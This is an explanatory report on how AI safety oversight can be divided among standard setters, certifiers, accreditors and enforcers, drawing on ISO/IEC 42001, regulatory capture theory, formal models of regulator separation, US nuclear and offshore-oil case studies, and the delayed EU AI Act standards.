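# Who sets, checks and enforces AI safety rules: dividing standard setting, certification, accreditation and enforcement

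## The four roles in an oversight system

Overseeing a dangerous technology means deciding what its builders must do, finding out whether they do it, and acting when they don't. Aviation, banking, medicine and nuclear power have long-standing arrangements for this. Artificial intelligence has only the beginnings of such a system, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about how to complete it.

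An oversight system has four roles. Standard setting is writing the requirements. Certification is checking whether a developer meets them, and is done by someone other than the developer. Accreditation is deciding which certifiers are competent and independent enough to rely on. Enforcement is using legal power to penalize or stop those who fail to meet the requirements. One agency can hold all four roles, or four unrelated bodies can hold one each, but most real systems fall somewhere in between.

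People in AI policy use the words for these jobs loosely. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that they treat "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to expose its faults) as interchangeable, and warns that stakeholders then expect different things from the same exercise. Product safety has a more settled vocabulary for this work, which it calls conformity assessment. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains the vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The formal definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies that publish many of their standards jointly.

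### What each role decides

| Role | Question | Decision it produces | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | What must a developer, model or safety process satisfy? | A written requirement | Nobody by itself; developers, once a law, contract or certificate refers to it |
| Certification | Does this developer, model or process meet the requirement? | A certificate, or a refusal | The developer, for as long as it wants to keep the certificate |
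| Accreditation | Is this certifier competent and independent enough? | An accreditation, or a government license to certify | The certifier |
| Enforcement | What should happen to a developer or certifier that breaks the rules? | A fine, an order, a restriction or a ban | The developer or certifier, whether or not it agreed |

ISO and IEC use the word "standard" only for a document based on consensus and approved by a recognized body. Standard setting is broader, because legislatures and agencies do the same job when they write binding rules. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a performance standard for a water pipe specifies the pressure it must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer, while a design standard requires copper of a certain gauge. They favor performance standards where possible, because these leave room for new methods. That sounds right for AI, but it depends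 on being able to measure performance, and the measurements for some of the gravest dangers are still poor. The choice of what to cover matters as much. If a standard for coffee pots covers only the cord, a certifier can apply it flawlessly and still certify a pot with a dangerous heating element.

Only a statement by a third party counts as certification. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines the first party as the provider of the thing being assessed, the second party as someone with a user's interest in it, and the third party as someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A company's statement about itself is a declaration, and even a distinguished consultant is doing first-party work if the company controls that work. This distinction often comes up when AI companies hire outside testers.

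ISO and IEC class regulators that protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users. That distinction is too fine for AI policy, where checks by an agency and checks by a private firm are competing ways to do the same job. Carnahan and Phelps don't apply it strictly either, and describe government certification programs for things ranging from meat to amusement rides. A certificate has no legal force by itself, and ISO/IEC note that the assurance it gives is not a contractual or legal guarantee.

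Accreditation evaluates the certifier and does not directly evaluate any developer. The older ISO/IEC definition, which Carnahan and Phelps quote, covers only competence. The 2020 wording, which the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X reproduces on its *Accreditation* page, adds impartiality and consistent operation. Governments sometimes accredit certifiers under another name. The US workplace safety agency "recognizes" private testing laboratories, and the Federal Communications Commission approves the private bodies that certify radio transmitters.

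The ISO/IEC vocabulary does not cover enforcement and explicitly leaves out the concept of compliance. Enforcement requires legal power, and it affects how much the other roles must do. For children's products, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission combines mandatory third-party testing with import checks, recalls, and civil and criminal penalties. Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's own declaration is generally suitable when failure would do little harm, or when there are suitable penalties and ways to remove bad products from the market. A regulator with strong enforcement can therefore sometimes accept weak certification. This approach looks worse for the most capable AI systems, because the possible harm is large and a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it for anyone to download.

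### Activities that resemble the four roles

Testing, which AI researchers usually call evaluation, measures something by a set procedure, but it need not end in a judgment. For example, evaluators can score a model on questions about dangerous viruses before anyone has decided what score is too high. Bogen recommends that evaluators set that threshold before they run the test, which is sensible because a developer who sees a disappointing result will be tempted to change it.

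An audit is a method of checking in which an auditor gathers records and other evidence and compares them with requirements set beforehand. Certifiers use audits, as do accreditors, who call them assessments, and a company can also audit itself. A certifier reviews the evidence and then decides separately whether to issue a certificate, so knowing that a company has been audited doesn't establish who audited it or whether it was certified.

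Licensing gives permission to operate. Operating without a license is illegal, whereas a company without a certificate may lose only some customers. A licensing authority can require a certificate as a condition of the license, and it can later revoke the license, which is a form of enforcement. Some documents serve as both certificate and license. For example, an aircraft's airworthiness certificate is also part of its legal permission to fly.

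Adjudication means deciding disputes. When a company contests a fine, the enforcer defends it and a court or tribunal rules. Some agencies have their own judges, which is convenient for the agencies, but the companies that appear before those judges regularly complain about the arrangement.

Accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to others. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and issues recommendations, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The usual argument for this arrangement is that pilots and engineers speak more freely to someone who cannot punish them. The investigators then report their findings to whoever writes the requirements.

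### One chain from end to end: ISO/IEC 42001

AI already has one working example of three of the four roles. In December 2023, a joint ISO and IEC committee published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies and processes an organization uses to pursue its objectives. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

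ISO does not inspect companies or issue certificates. A company that wants a certificate goes to a certifier such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). The certifier's auditors compare the company's written policies with the standard, then check whether staff follow them. If the evidence is good enough, the certifier issues a certificate for a stated scope and later returns for surveillance audits.

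A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), governs how certifiers do this. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for management-system certifiers. The additions cover conflicts of interest, the technical knowledge auditors need, how much time an audit should take, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate.

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) then assesses the certifiers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* page lists ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 as the standards for accrediting them. UKAS gave BSI its first accreditation for this work in 2025, and LRQA, a competing certifier, has since obtained one too. BSI also holds accreditations from a Dutch body and, as BSI (2026) announced in March, an American one. None of this is compulsory, and BSI complains in its *Annual Report & Accounts 2025* of unaccredited providers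 in the same market.

Nobody in this chain can fine a developer or stop it from training or releasing a model. BSI can at most withdraw a client's certificate, and UKAS can at most withdraw BSI's accreditation. Those sanctions matter only as much as customers care about them. A government could attach legal consequences to the certificate, but it would have to do so from outside the chain.

The certificate also covers less than its name suggests, because certification assesses how a company manages AI. CEPA lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders, in some cases for only parts of their AI operations, and notes that certification does not guarantee that Anthropic's Claude "cannot be misused". A developer could in principle run an orderly risk process, decide that a serious danger was acceptable, release the model and keep its certificate.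 The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) presents a working group's proposal to address this problem by combining management-system certification with certification of the product itself.

BSI both develops standards and works as a certifier. It is the United Kingdom's national standards body and the British member of ISO and IEC, and it sells the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, which contains the rules for certifiers like itself. Its revenue in 2025 was £748.9 million. The division that develops and sells standards brought in £85.6 million of this, and the two divisions that certify, test, audit and train brought in £601.3 million, about four fifths of the total. BSI says its commercial services help to fund the standards work.

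The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) between BSI and the British government puts a "ring fence" between BSI's standards work and its commercial businesses. BSI may spend government grants only on standards work, its managers must not run that work to favor the commercial businesses, and British Standards must not discriminate between certifiers. These protections are real, and BSI could not have shaped 42001 and 42006 alone because an international committee wrote them. But the memorandum is not legally binding, and BSI (2024) acknowledges that no statute underpins its status as the national body. The ring fence also lets certification profits support standards work, and under the memorandum those profits are normally expected to cover losses on that work. This gives the standards writers a stake in the certification business doing well, though it isn't evidence that BSI has changed a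 standard to benefit that business.

### Frontier developers and their frameworks

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer itself usually writes the document that deals most directly with its models' dangers. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

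These documents usually list dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and the level of capability at which each becomes serious. The developer commits to test for that level and to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches it. These commitments address what people fear from frontier AI much more directly than a management-system certificate does. However, the developer sets the standard it has to meet and can revise it. Its statement that it has met the standard is a declaration in the ISO/IEC sense until an outsider checks. Some laws now require developers to publish a framework, which gives an enforcer commitments to hold them to, but developers still decide most of the content.

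### Degrees of separation

The roles can be separated to different degrees. BSI has different divisions for writing standards and for certifying, with partly separate accounts, but both are under one board. BSI and UKAS are more fully separated because they are different organizations.

Separate organizations can still depend on each other for money. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it checks has a reason to keep them happy, whatever its legal form. If one minister can also appoint and dismiss the heads of both the standard setter and the enforcer, the two bodies may answer to the same person despite having separate offices and budgets. A full description of any arrangement therefore has to cover staff, legal identity, funding and appointments, because a system can separate the roles well in one of these respects and poorly in another.

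ISO and IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another organization's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that no developer controls can still be partial, for example because it hopes for more work. Bogen suggests looking at conduct: who decides which systems the assessor sees, what questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings become public. She also notes that people inside a company have the advantage of direct and privileged access to its systems. A more distant outside assessor may lack that access unless somebody compels the developer to provide it.

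### Capture and speed

Two tests recur in judging how to divide the roles. One is whether the division resists regulatory capture, in which an overseer's decisions are steered to serve those it oversees, or another narrow group, instead of the public. A government can also steer an overseer's decisions, either to help its own companies win a race or to punish a company it dislikes.

The other test is whether the people in each role can do their work before the technology moves on. ISO and IEC published the requirements in December 2023 and the rules for certifying against them in July 2025. In those nineteen months, frontier developers released several generations of models. The memorandum between BSI and the government lists slow, rigid and out-of-date standards among the problems both sides should work against.

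The tests often conflict. With separate bodies, a company or a minister has to win over more than one of them to get its way, but each handover takes time. However, four bodies that recruit from the same few companies and depend on their fees may be no harder to capture than one, and a single agency with too few engineers can be slower than four separate bodies.

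## Regulatory capture and the case for splitting roles

Most arguments for dividing oversight among several bodies rest on the theory of regulatory capture. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", rather than mainly to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. Readers have nonetheless identified the idea with him ever since.

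Stigler worried less about weak rules than about industries getting the state to pay them subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. An AI regulator could do something similar by requiring a license that only the largest developers can afford, so strict rules don't prove that a regulator is independent.

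Later definitions are narrower. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) uses a definition under which regulation is captured if it repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and if the industry intends this shift and acts to cause it. Both parts are hard to prove. In the 1990s, for example, a US bank regulator issued a rule on late fees that helped Citibank win a pending Supreme Court case against a customer. That looks like capture, but one can argue that freeing banks from fifty different state rules makes credit cheaper for everybody. Kwak also warns that a bad outcome, even a financial crisis, doesn't prove that the policy was unreasonable when regulators chose it.

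### How overseers come under influence

The oldest explanation for regulatory capture is self-interest. An agency may depend on the companies it oversees for its funding, companies may support legislators who then pressure the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. Kwak's worst example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator that depended on fees from the banks it supervised and seems to have attracted them by promising lax regulation. Officials are more often influenced by the prospect of industry jobs than by bribes. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

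Regulators can come to depend on the industry's information without anyone being dishonest. An official with a deadline and a small staff will accept a company's analysis because they would otherwise have none. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this is especially likely with AI because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, adds that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more.

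Kwak's own contribution is "cultural capture", in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. He describes three mechanisms: people trust members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to those they know socially. The psychology behind this is fairly well supported. In one experiment, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than other officers. The evidence from regulation itself is mostly anecdotal, though some of the anecdotes are good. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An employee of the institution's regular federal regulator told an executive, "No, I'm one of you," when he introduced himself thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

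Critics asked Kwak how anyone could show that such influence changes decisions. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak 2016) concedes that this is a problem, since any regulatory decision has several possible explanations. This is a serious weakness in the theory as an account of the past, but it matters less for designing an institution. Rules against bribery would not address a shared outlook, and it would be odd to ignore that possibility because researchers can't measure it.

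For AI policy the best evidence so far comes from interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked 17 experts how the industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI:

| Channel of influence | Experts who named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
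| Media capture | 7 |

These numbers reflect what experts worry about, not how much any channel changes policy. The most common answer was agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers discuss and which measurements they treat as normal. This happens before anyone certifies or enforces anything, so separating the certifier from the enforcer would do little about it. Wei and colleagues mostly recommend other remedies, such as building expertise in government and civil society and funding research independently.

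Politicians can also steer an overseer through its budget and appointments. Stigler recognized that the state might single out an industry "to be used for alien purposes". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might persuade a central AI regulator to protect their work from competition. The paper uses this risk as an argument for private governance.

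Protecting an oversight body from industry pressure and protecting it from government pressure can require opposite arrangements. A government laboratory does not need a developer's business, but its head may need the minister's approval. A private certifier often needs the developer's business but not the minister's approval.

### The argument for separation

The case for separation assumes that some outside interest will try to steer an overseer and will sometimes succeed. The risk only has to be large enough to justify some inconvenience, so the case can hold even if Stigler's rule is too sweeping, as critics object. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication on economics and regulation, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Kwak observes that general interests sometimes defeat special ones, and he contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental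 Protection Agency, which tends to attract staff who care about the environment.

The case for separation also depends on capture being harder when an outsider has two bodies to win over. But a single effort may influence both. If a developer publishes the only serious research on how to test for a danger, the standard setter, certifier and enforcer will all read it. These bodies may also hire from the same few companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in both directions. This would weaken the personal ties but also shrink an already small pool of auditors.

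Even where it is hard to capture both bodies, splitting their roles helps only if the one that remains honest can do something useful alone. Designers easily overlook this because the four roles naturally form a chain. If the enforcer may act only after the certifier reports a failure, a developer that influences the certifier can also prevent enforcement, however independent the enforcer is. Likewise, an honest certifier's warning achieves little if it is confidential and the enforcer ignores it.

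Suppose that hiding a defect is worth 100 to a firm, and that silencing any one overseer costs 60. The firm could spend that money on bribery, lobbying, hiring former officials or funding friendly research.

| Arrangement | Cost to the firm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 60 | The firm hides the defect and gains 40 |
| Two bodies, either of which can raise an effective alarm | 120 | The firm gives up |
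| Two bodies, both of which must act before anything happens | 60 | The firm hides the defect and gains 40 |
| Either can raise an alarm, but they share experts, so silencing the second costs only 10 more | 70 | The firm hides the defect and gains 30 |
| Either can raise an alarm, but splitting the staff has cut the cost of silencing each to 45 | 90 | The firm hides the defect and gains 10 |

When both bodies must act, the firm needs to silence only one and can choose the cheaper. If silencing one costs 60 and silencing the other costs 30, the firm pays 30, compared with 60 when there was a single body. Separation therefore makes capture harder when bodies can act independently, but easier when each can block the rest.

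Requiring two agencies to agree can make a system much safer or much weaker, depending on what happens if neither acts. If a developer needs permission from both before it may release a model, either can stop the release by refusing, so the developer has to win over both. If the developer may release the model unless both agree to stop it, it only has to win over one.

The same arithmetic applies to honest mistakes. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont 2000) compares requiring two decision makers to both approve a project with letting either approve it alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. If both must approve, 1% of dangerous models and 81% of safe ones get through. If either may approve, the figures are 19% and 99%. Laffont notes that requiring both approvals is better when mistakes do great harm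 and bad projects are common, as may be the case in public health or security. The calculation assumes that the two decision makers' mistakes are unrelated, which won't be true of two certifiers that rely on the same flawed test.

### What the formal models show

The standard reference on when dividing regulators prevents collusion is *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999). In its model, a firm has private information, and the government relies on regulators to discover some of it and report what they find. But the regulators care about their own gain, and the firm earns extra profit if the information stays hidden, so a regulator and the firm can agree to hide it and share that profit. To prevent this, the government has to pay a regulator at least as much for reporting honestly as the secret deal would.

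Laffont and Martimort then split the monitoring between two regulators who each see a different part of the information, and show that this can reduce the regulators' discretion to engage in wasteful deals and leave society better off. To illustrate, suppose that hiding one regulator's discovery saves the firm 100 if the other regulator has found nothing, but only 30 if the other has already reported something damaging. A single regulator who knows everything can demand up to 100 when hiding the discovery saves the firm that much. A regulator who doesn't know what the other has found, and wants an offer the firm will certainly accept, can demand only 30. The government can therefore keep that regulator honest with a smaller reward.

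That reasoning depends on what Laffont and Martimort call "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its private circumstances. The result still holds if the firm's preferences or the order of events change, but only under this restriction. The proof doesn't cover a regulator who demands 100 and risks a refusal.

A larger problem is that the regulators may collude. Laffont, writing a year later, called this the major weakness of arguments for separation. If the regulators collude perfectly, they behave like one regulator and the benefit disappears. The government can make collusion harder by giving them different information, but this weakens the case for separation somewhat, and the protection has to be maintained. Laffont also warns against having bodies supervise each other, since each can then easily repay the other's leniency. AI certifiers that review one another's work would face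 the same temptation.

Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, study a division that is closer to safety regulation. One monitor inspects a firm before any accident, and another investigates after one. The firm can save money by neglecting safety, and it can bribe the inspector to hide this. If a single body does both jobs, the firm can pay the bribe whether or not an accident happens. If a separate investigator may discover the bribe, the firm pays only when the investigator finds nothing, so each payment must be larger to offer the same amount on average.

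Splitting the jobs between two bodies reduces the reward needed to keep the inspector honest, because larger bribes are disproportionately hard to hide. Let *S* be what the firm expects to save by bribing the inspector, *k(b)* the value to the inspector of a bribe *b* after the trouble and risk of hiding it, and *α* the probability that no later investigation succeeds. The required reward is *k(S)* when one body does both jobs, but only *αk(S/α)* when two bodies do them. Suppose *S* = 100, *α* = 0.8 and *k(b)* = *b* − *b*²/400. With one body, the firm offers a bribe of 100, which is worth 75 to the inspector. With two, it offers 125 in the 80% of cases where no later investigation will succeed, which is worth 68.75 on average. The government can therefore pay the inspector about 8% less.

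In this model, the gain from separation disappears if hiding a bribe always costs the same proportion of the bribe, or if the monitors were already honest. Hiriart and colleagues first assume that the inspector expects the investigator to be honest. When they let the firm plan to bribe both, the government must also reward the investigator, and separation is cheaper only under some conditions. They also expect separation to lead to more investigations, and so possibly to larger budgets.

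Hiriart and colleagues apply the result to Canada, where the Department of Transport once wrote aviation rules, licensed airlines, ran airports and air traffic control, and investigated crashes in the system it had built. Canada later moved the investigations to a separate board. The US Department of Energy instead merged two safety offices, a decision they question. For AI, their argument supports having incidents investigated by a body separate from the one that approved the model. But investigating after a disaster is too late for the gravest dangers, so this body would also have to examine near misses and smaller failures.

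All of these models treat capture as a deal between people who know they are hiding something. They are much less useful for understanding capture that arises because officials depend on the industry's information or share its outlook. If an official believes a developer's argument that a test result is harmless, a larger reward for reporting defects will not change what the official reports.

### The case for keeping roles together

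People who write requirements learn a lot from watching companies try to meet them. A single agency can have the same engineers write requirements and check compliance, and an inspector who finds a useless requirement can easily tell the colleagues who wrote it. If two bodies split the work, each needs people who understand frontier models, and there aren't many. Laffont advised developing countries with few trained regulators to centralize at first, train more people, and then partly decentralize as the rules became more sophisticated. Rich countries have a similar shortage of people trained to regulate AI, so this advice seems relevant to them.

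Governments may not carry out the second step. In *Foundations for the future*, a study of how to design AI institutions, Stix (2021) warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist. A combined agency will have built up staff, allies and habits by the time anyone tries to divide it. One compromise is to start with a single agency but set a date in law for reviewing its structure, though legislators can ignore the review.

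A single agency is also easier to blame. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks faced four major federal regulators, and none had consumer protection as its primary job. Each could reasonably see unfair mortgages as another agency's responsibility. Dividing oversight may even lower standards where companies can choose their regulator, as the Office of Thrift Supervision's search for fee-paying banks suggests. In the models, by contrast, the firm has to face both regulators.

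Combining roles also avoids the delays of handing work from one body to another, though it doesn't guarantee speed. Stigler cites an estimate that administrative costs, including delay, at the Federal Power Commission, a single agency with heavy procedures, raised the price of gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6%. Still, a dangerous model can spread in days, and an enforcer that has to wait for another body's finding may act too late even if both are honest.

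These considerations favor combining some roles while keeping a few others independent. For example, standard writers and inspectors could share technical staff if an outside investigator could obtain the same evidence and publish a warning without their permission. This would lose less expertise than separating every role, and it would protect against the most important failure, in which one captured office hides a problem from everyone else.

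### Splitting conflicting goals

Another argument for dividing an agency is that its goals may conflict, such as helping an industry grow and keeping it safe. This argument applies even if nobody corrupts the agency. Eric Biber, a law professor, argues in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that such agencies tend to neglect goals that are hard to measure when they conflict with goals that are easier to measure. Prevented accidents, for example, are harder to measure than new power plants or tax revenue. Rachel Barkow argues in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that conflicting duties can also lead to capture, because a well-organized industry will push the agency toward the duty the industry prefers. Barkow recommends looking beyond formal independence to matters such as funding and limits on officials' later employment.

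Laffont describes a more formal version from the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. Suppose an agency earns credit only when it reaches a decision. Once it finds good evidence for approving a project, it has little reason to look for evidence against it, because conflicting evidence might prevent a decision. Two advocates, each rewarded for finding evidence for one side, will search harder. But splitting the role makes coordination worse, and Laffont says that which effect is larger is an empirical question.

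The United States has tried separating safety regulation from other goals in several industries, including aviation, where the safety agency once had a duty to promote flying. Its experience with nuclear power and offshore oil shows more about what splitting an agency can and can't do.

#### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for encouraging private nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s critics doubted that it could do both. Public hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the commission's own experts thought its safety requirements rested on weak evidence. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, while research, promotion and nuclear weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Department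 of Energy.

The new regulator no longer had to promote nuclear power, but it inherited the old one's regulatory staff and rules. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator's practices. It also found that a similar sequence of events had begun at an Ohio plant in 1977, and that no warning had reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Four years may be too short to judge a new agency, but the accident shows that changing an agency's legal purpose doesn't quickly change what its staff consider normal.

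Nuclear weapons plants offer a rough comparison, because Congress left the safety of most of them with the department that ran them. In 1989 federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, and its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had by then created an outside board to oversee such plants, but the board could only make recommendations. Secrecy and the pressure to produce weapons also contributed to the problems at Rocky Flats, so the lack of a separate regulator can't explain all of the difference. The comparison is still some evidence that civilian nuclear power benefited from having its own regulator.

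The political conflict between growth and safety also continued after the breakup. Supporters of nuclear power complain that a regulator with only a safety goal is blamed for dangerous plants but gets no credit for useful ones. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power's benefits. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, and the next month he fired one of its commissioners. Fifty years after being separated from the agency that promoted nuclear power, the regulator was still exposed to pressure from the White House.

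#### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated their safety. This closely fits the problem Biber describes, because revenue arrives every year and a major blowout may not happen for decades. The agency's staff also had the personal ties to industry that Kwak describes. The department's inspector general reported in 2010 that staff in a Louisiana office had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one inspector had checked a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company. Many of the inspectors had worked in the industry and grown up in the same towns as its employees.

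In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. Within weeks the Interior Secretary ordered the Minerals Management Service to be split into three offices. One would collect revenue, another would handle leasing, and the third, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, would inspect and penalize operators. The full separation took effect in October 2011.

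Safety officials no longer had to raise money from the companies they inspected. The government also hired more inspectors and required offshore operators to adopt safety management systems. It is hard to credit the breakup for all these changes, because the spill would have created pressure for stricter rules anyway. The inspectors still came largely from the same towns and industry. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing deficiencies in its investigations, environmental oversight and enforcement.

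All three offices still answered to the Secretary of the Interior. The presidential commission on the spill had wanted a more independent safety agency, with a director serving a fixed term, but the government did not go that far. The safety bureau issued a stricter well-control rule in 2016, then relaxed parts of it in 2019 under a new administration that wanted more drilling.

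## Standard setting: who writes the requirements

The American well-control rule requires oil companies to follow standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which is also the industry's main lobbying group. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill thought the lobbying compromised the institute as a standard setter. Governments still routinely use private standards, for products from toys to elevators, because they rarely employ enough engineers to write the details themselves. The European Union chose this approach for much of its AI law.

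### How standards bodies work

Most countries have one national standards body. Some are private, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany, and others are part of the government. ISO admits one member per country, and the IEC works in much the same way. European national bodies also belong to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards. They must adopt every European standard unaltered and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. They don't have to do either for ISO standards.

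National standards bodies, not companies, vote in these organizations. Each body brings together experts from companies, universities, government and civil society to agree on a national position, and nominates some of them to write drafts in working groups. The experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel. The ISO and IEC committee on AI has 51 participating members and 26 observers, according to *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge's 2026 study of how the EU steers standard setting. Its European counterpart, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21, has more than 1,000 experts.

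An ISO standard starts as a proposal that the members of a committee vote on. A working group writes a draft, the committee comments on it, and all national members then vote and comment in a stage called the enquiry. A final vote may follow before publication. The process usually takes about three years.

Committees are supposed to decide by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". This does not require unanimity. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes a committee in which civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object to a decision. The committee could still declare a consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections.

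Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the right to exploit their contributions, for the benefit of the national bodies, which sell the finished documents. The income helps to pay for the committees and gives standards bodies a strong reason to resist publishing standards for free, even those that a law relies on.

### The American and European arrangements

In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) coordinates private standard setters and represents the country in ISO. ANSI approves the procedures of more than 200 organizations that write standards, but doesn't write any itself. Several of these organizations may cover the same subject. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government laboratory that does measurement research and publishes guidance, including a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST can't compel companies to follow its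 guidance. Under a 1995 law, federal agencies must use private consensus standards where practical.

The EU recognizes only three organizations as writers of European standards: CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications institute ETSI. A European company therefore can't shop around for a more lenient standard as easily as an American one, but whoever dominates the one relevant committee gains much more than they would in the US. Mueller and Yoo accept that competition among American standard setters could produce a race to the bottom. They think fear of government regulation and bad publicity would usually prevent it, which seems optimistic for technical choices the public never hears about.

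### From a European request to legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonized standards. The European Commission, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes how this works:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request that says which legal requirements the standards must cover, and by when.
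2. If they accept it, a technical committee writes the drafts. Commission officials may attend as observers without a vote. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry.
3. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the law and its own request.
4. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A company that follows the cited standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

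After the Commission cites a standard, member states and the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show in another way that it complies with the law. Few companies want to do that, so a voluntary standard can in practice define what the law requires. If the committee writes a weak standard and the Commission cites it, companies get legal protection for weak safeguards.

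### The late standards for the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records the missed deadlines for the standards behind these rules. Digital Policy Alert (2026) gives the exact dates for the first one to take effect.

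| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC create JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| February 2025 | Commission officials review all the drafts |
| June 2025 | After the first deadline passes, the Commission updates its request and sets a deadline of August 2025, which the committee also misses |
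| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
| June 2026 | Parliament and the member states approve a delay to the high-risk rules |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management systems |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286, the first harmonized standard for the AI Act |

JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 more in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. As of October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only one with legal effect under the Act. It covers how a provider organizes its work, so following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate or secure.

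The delay had several causes, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. The Commission made its first request more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts began writing standards for a law that could still change. They also couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing management-system standard, because it deals with risks to the organization rather than the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the Act covers. In February 2025 a dozen Commission officials found problems with the drafts' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Some of the questions also have no technical answer. Engineers can measure how often a hiring system rejects qualified women and men, but they can't determine from measurements alone how large a difference is acceptable.

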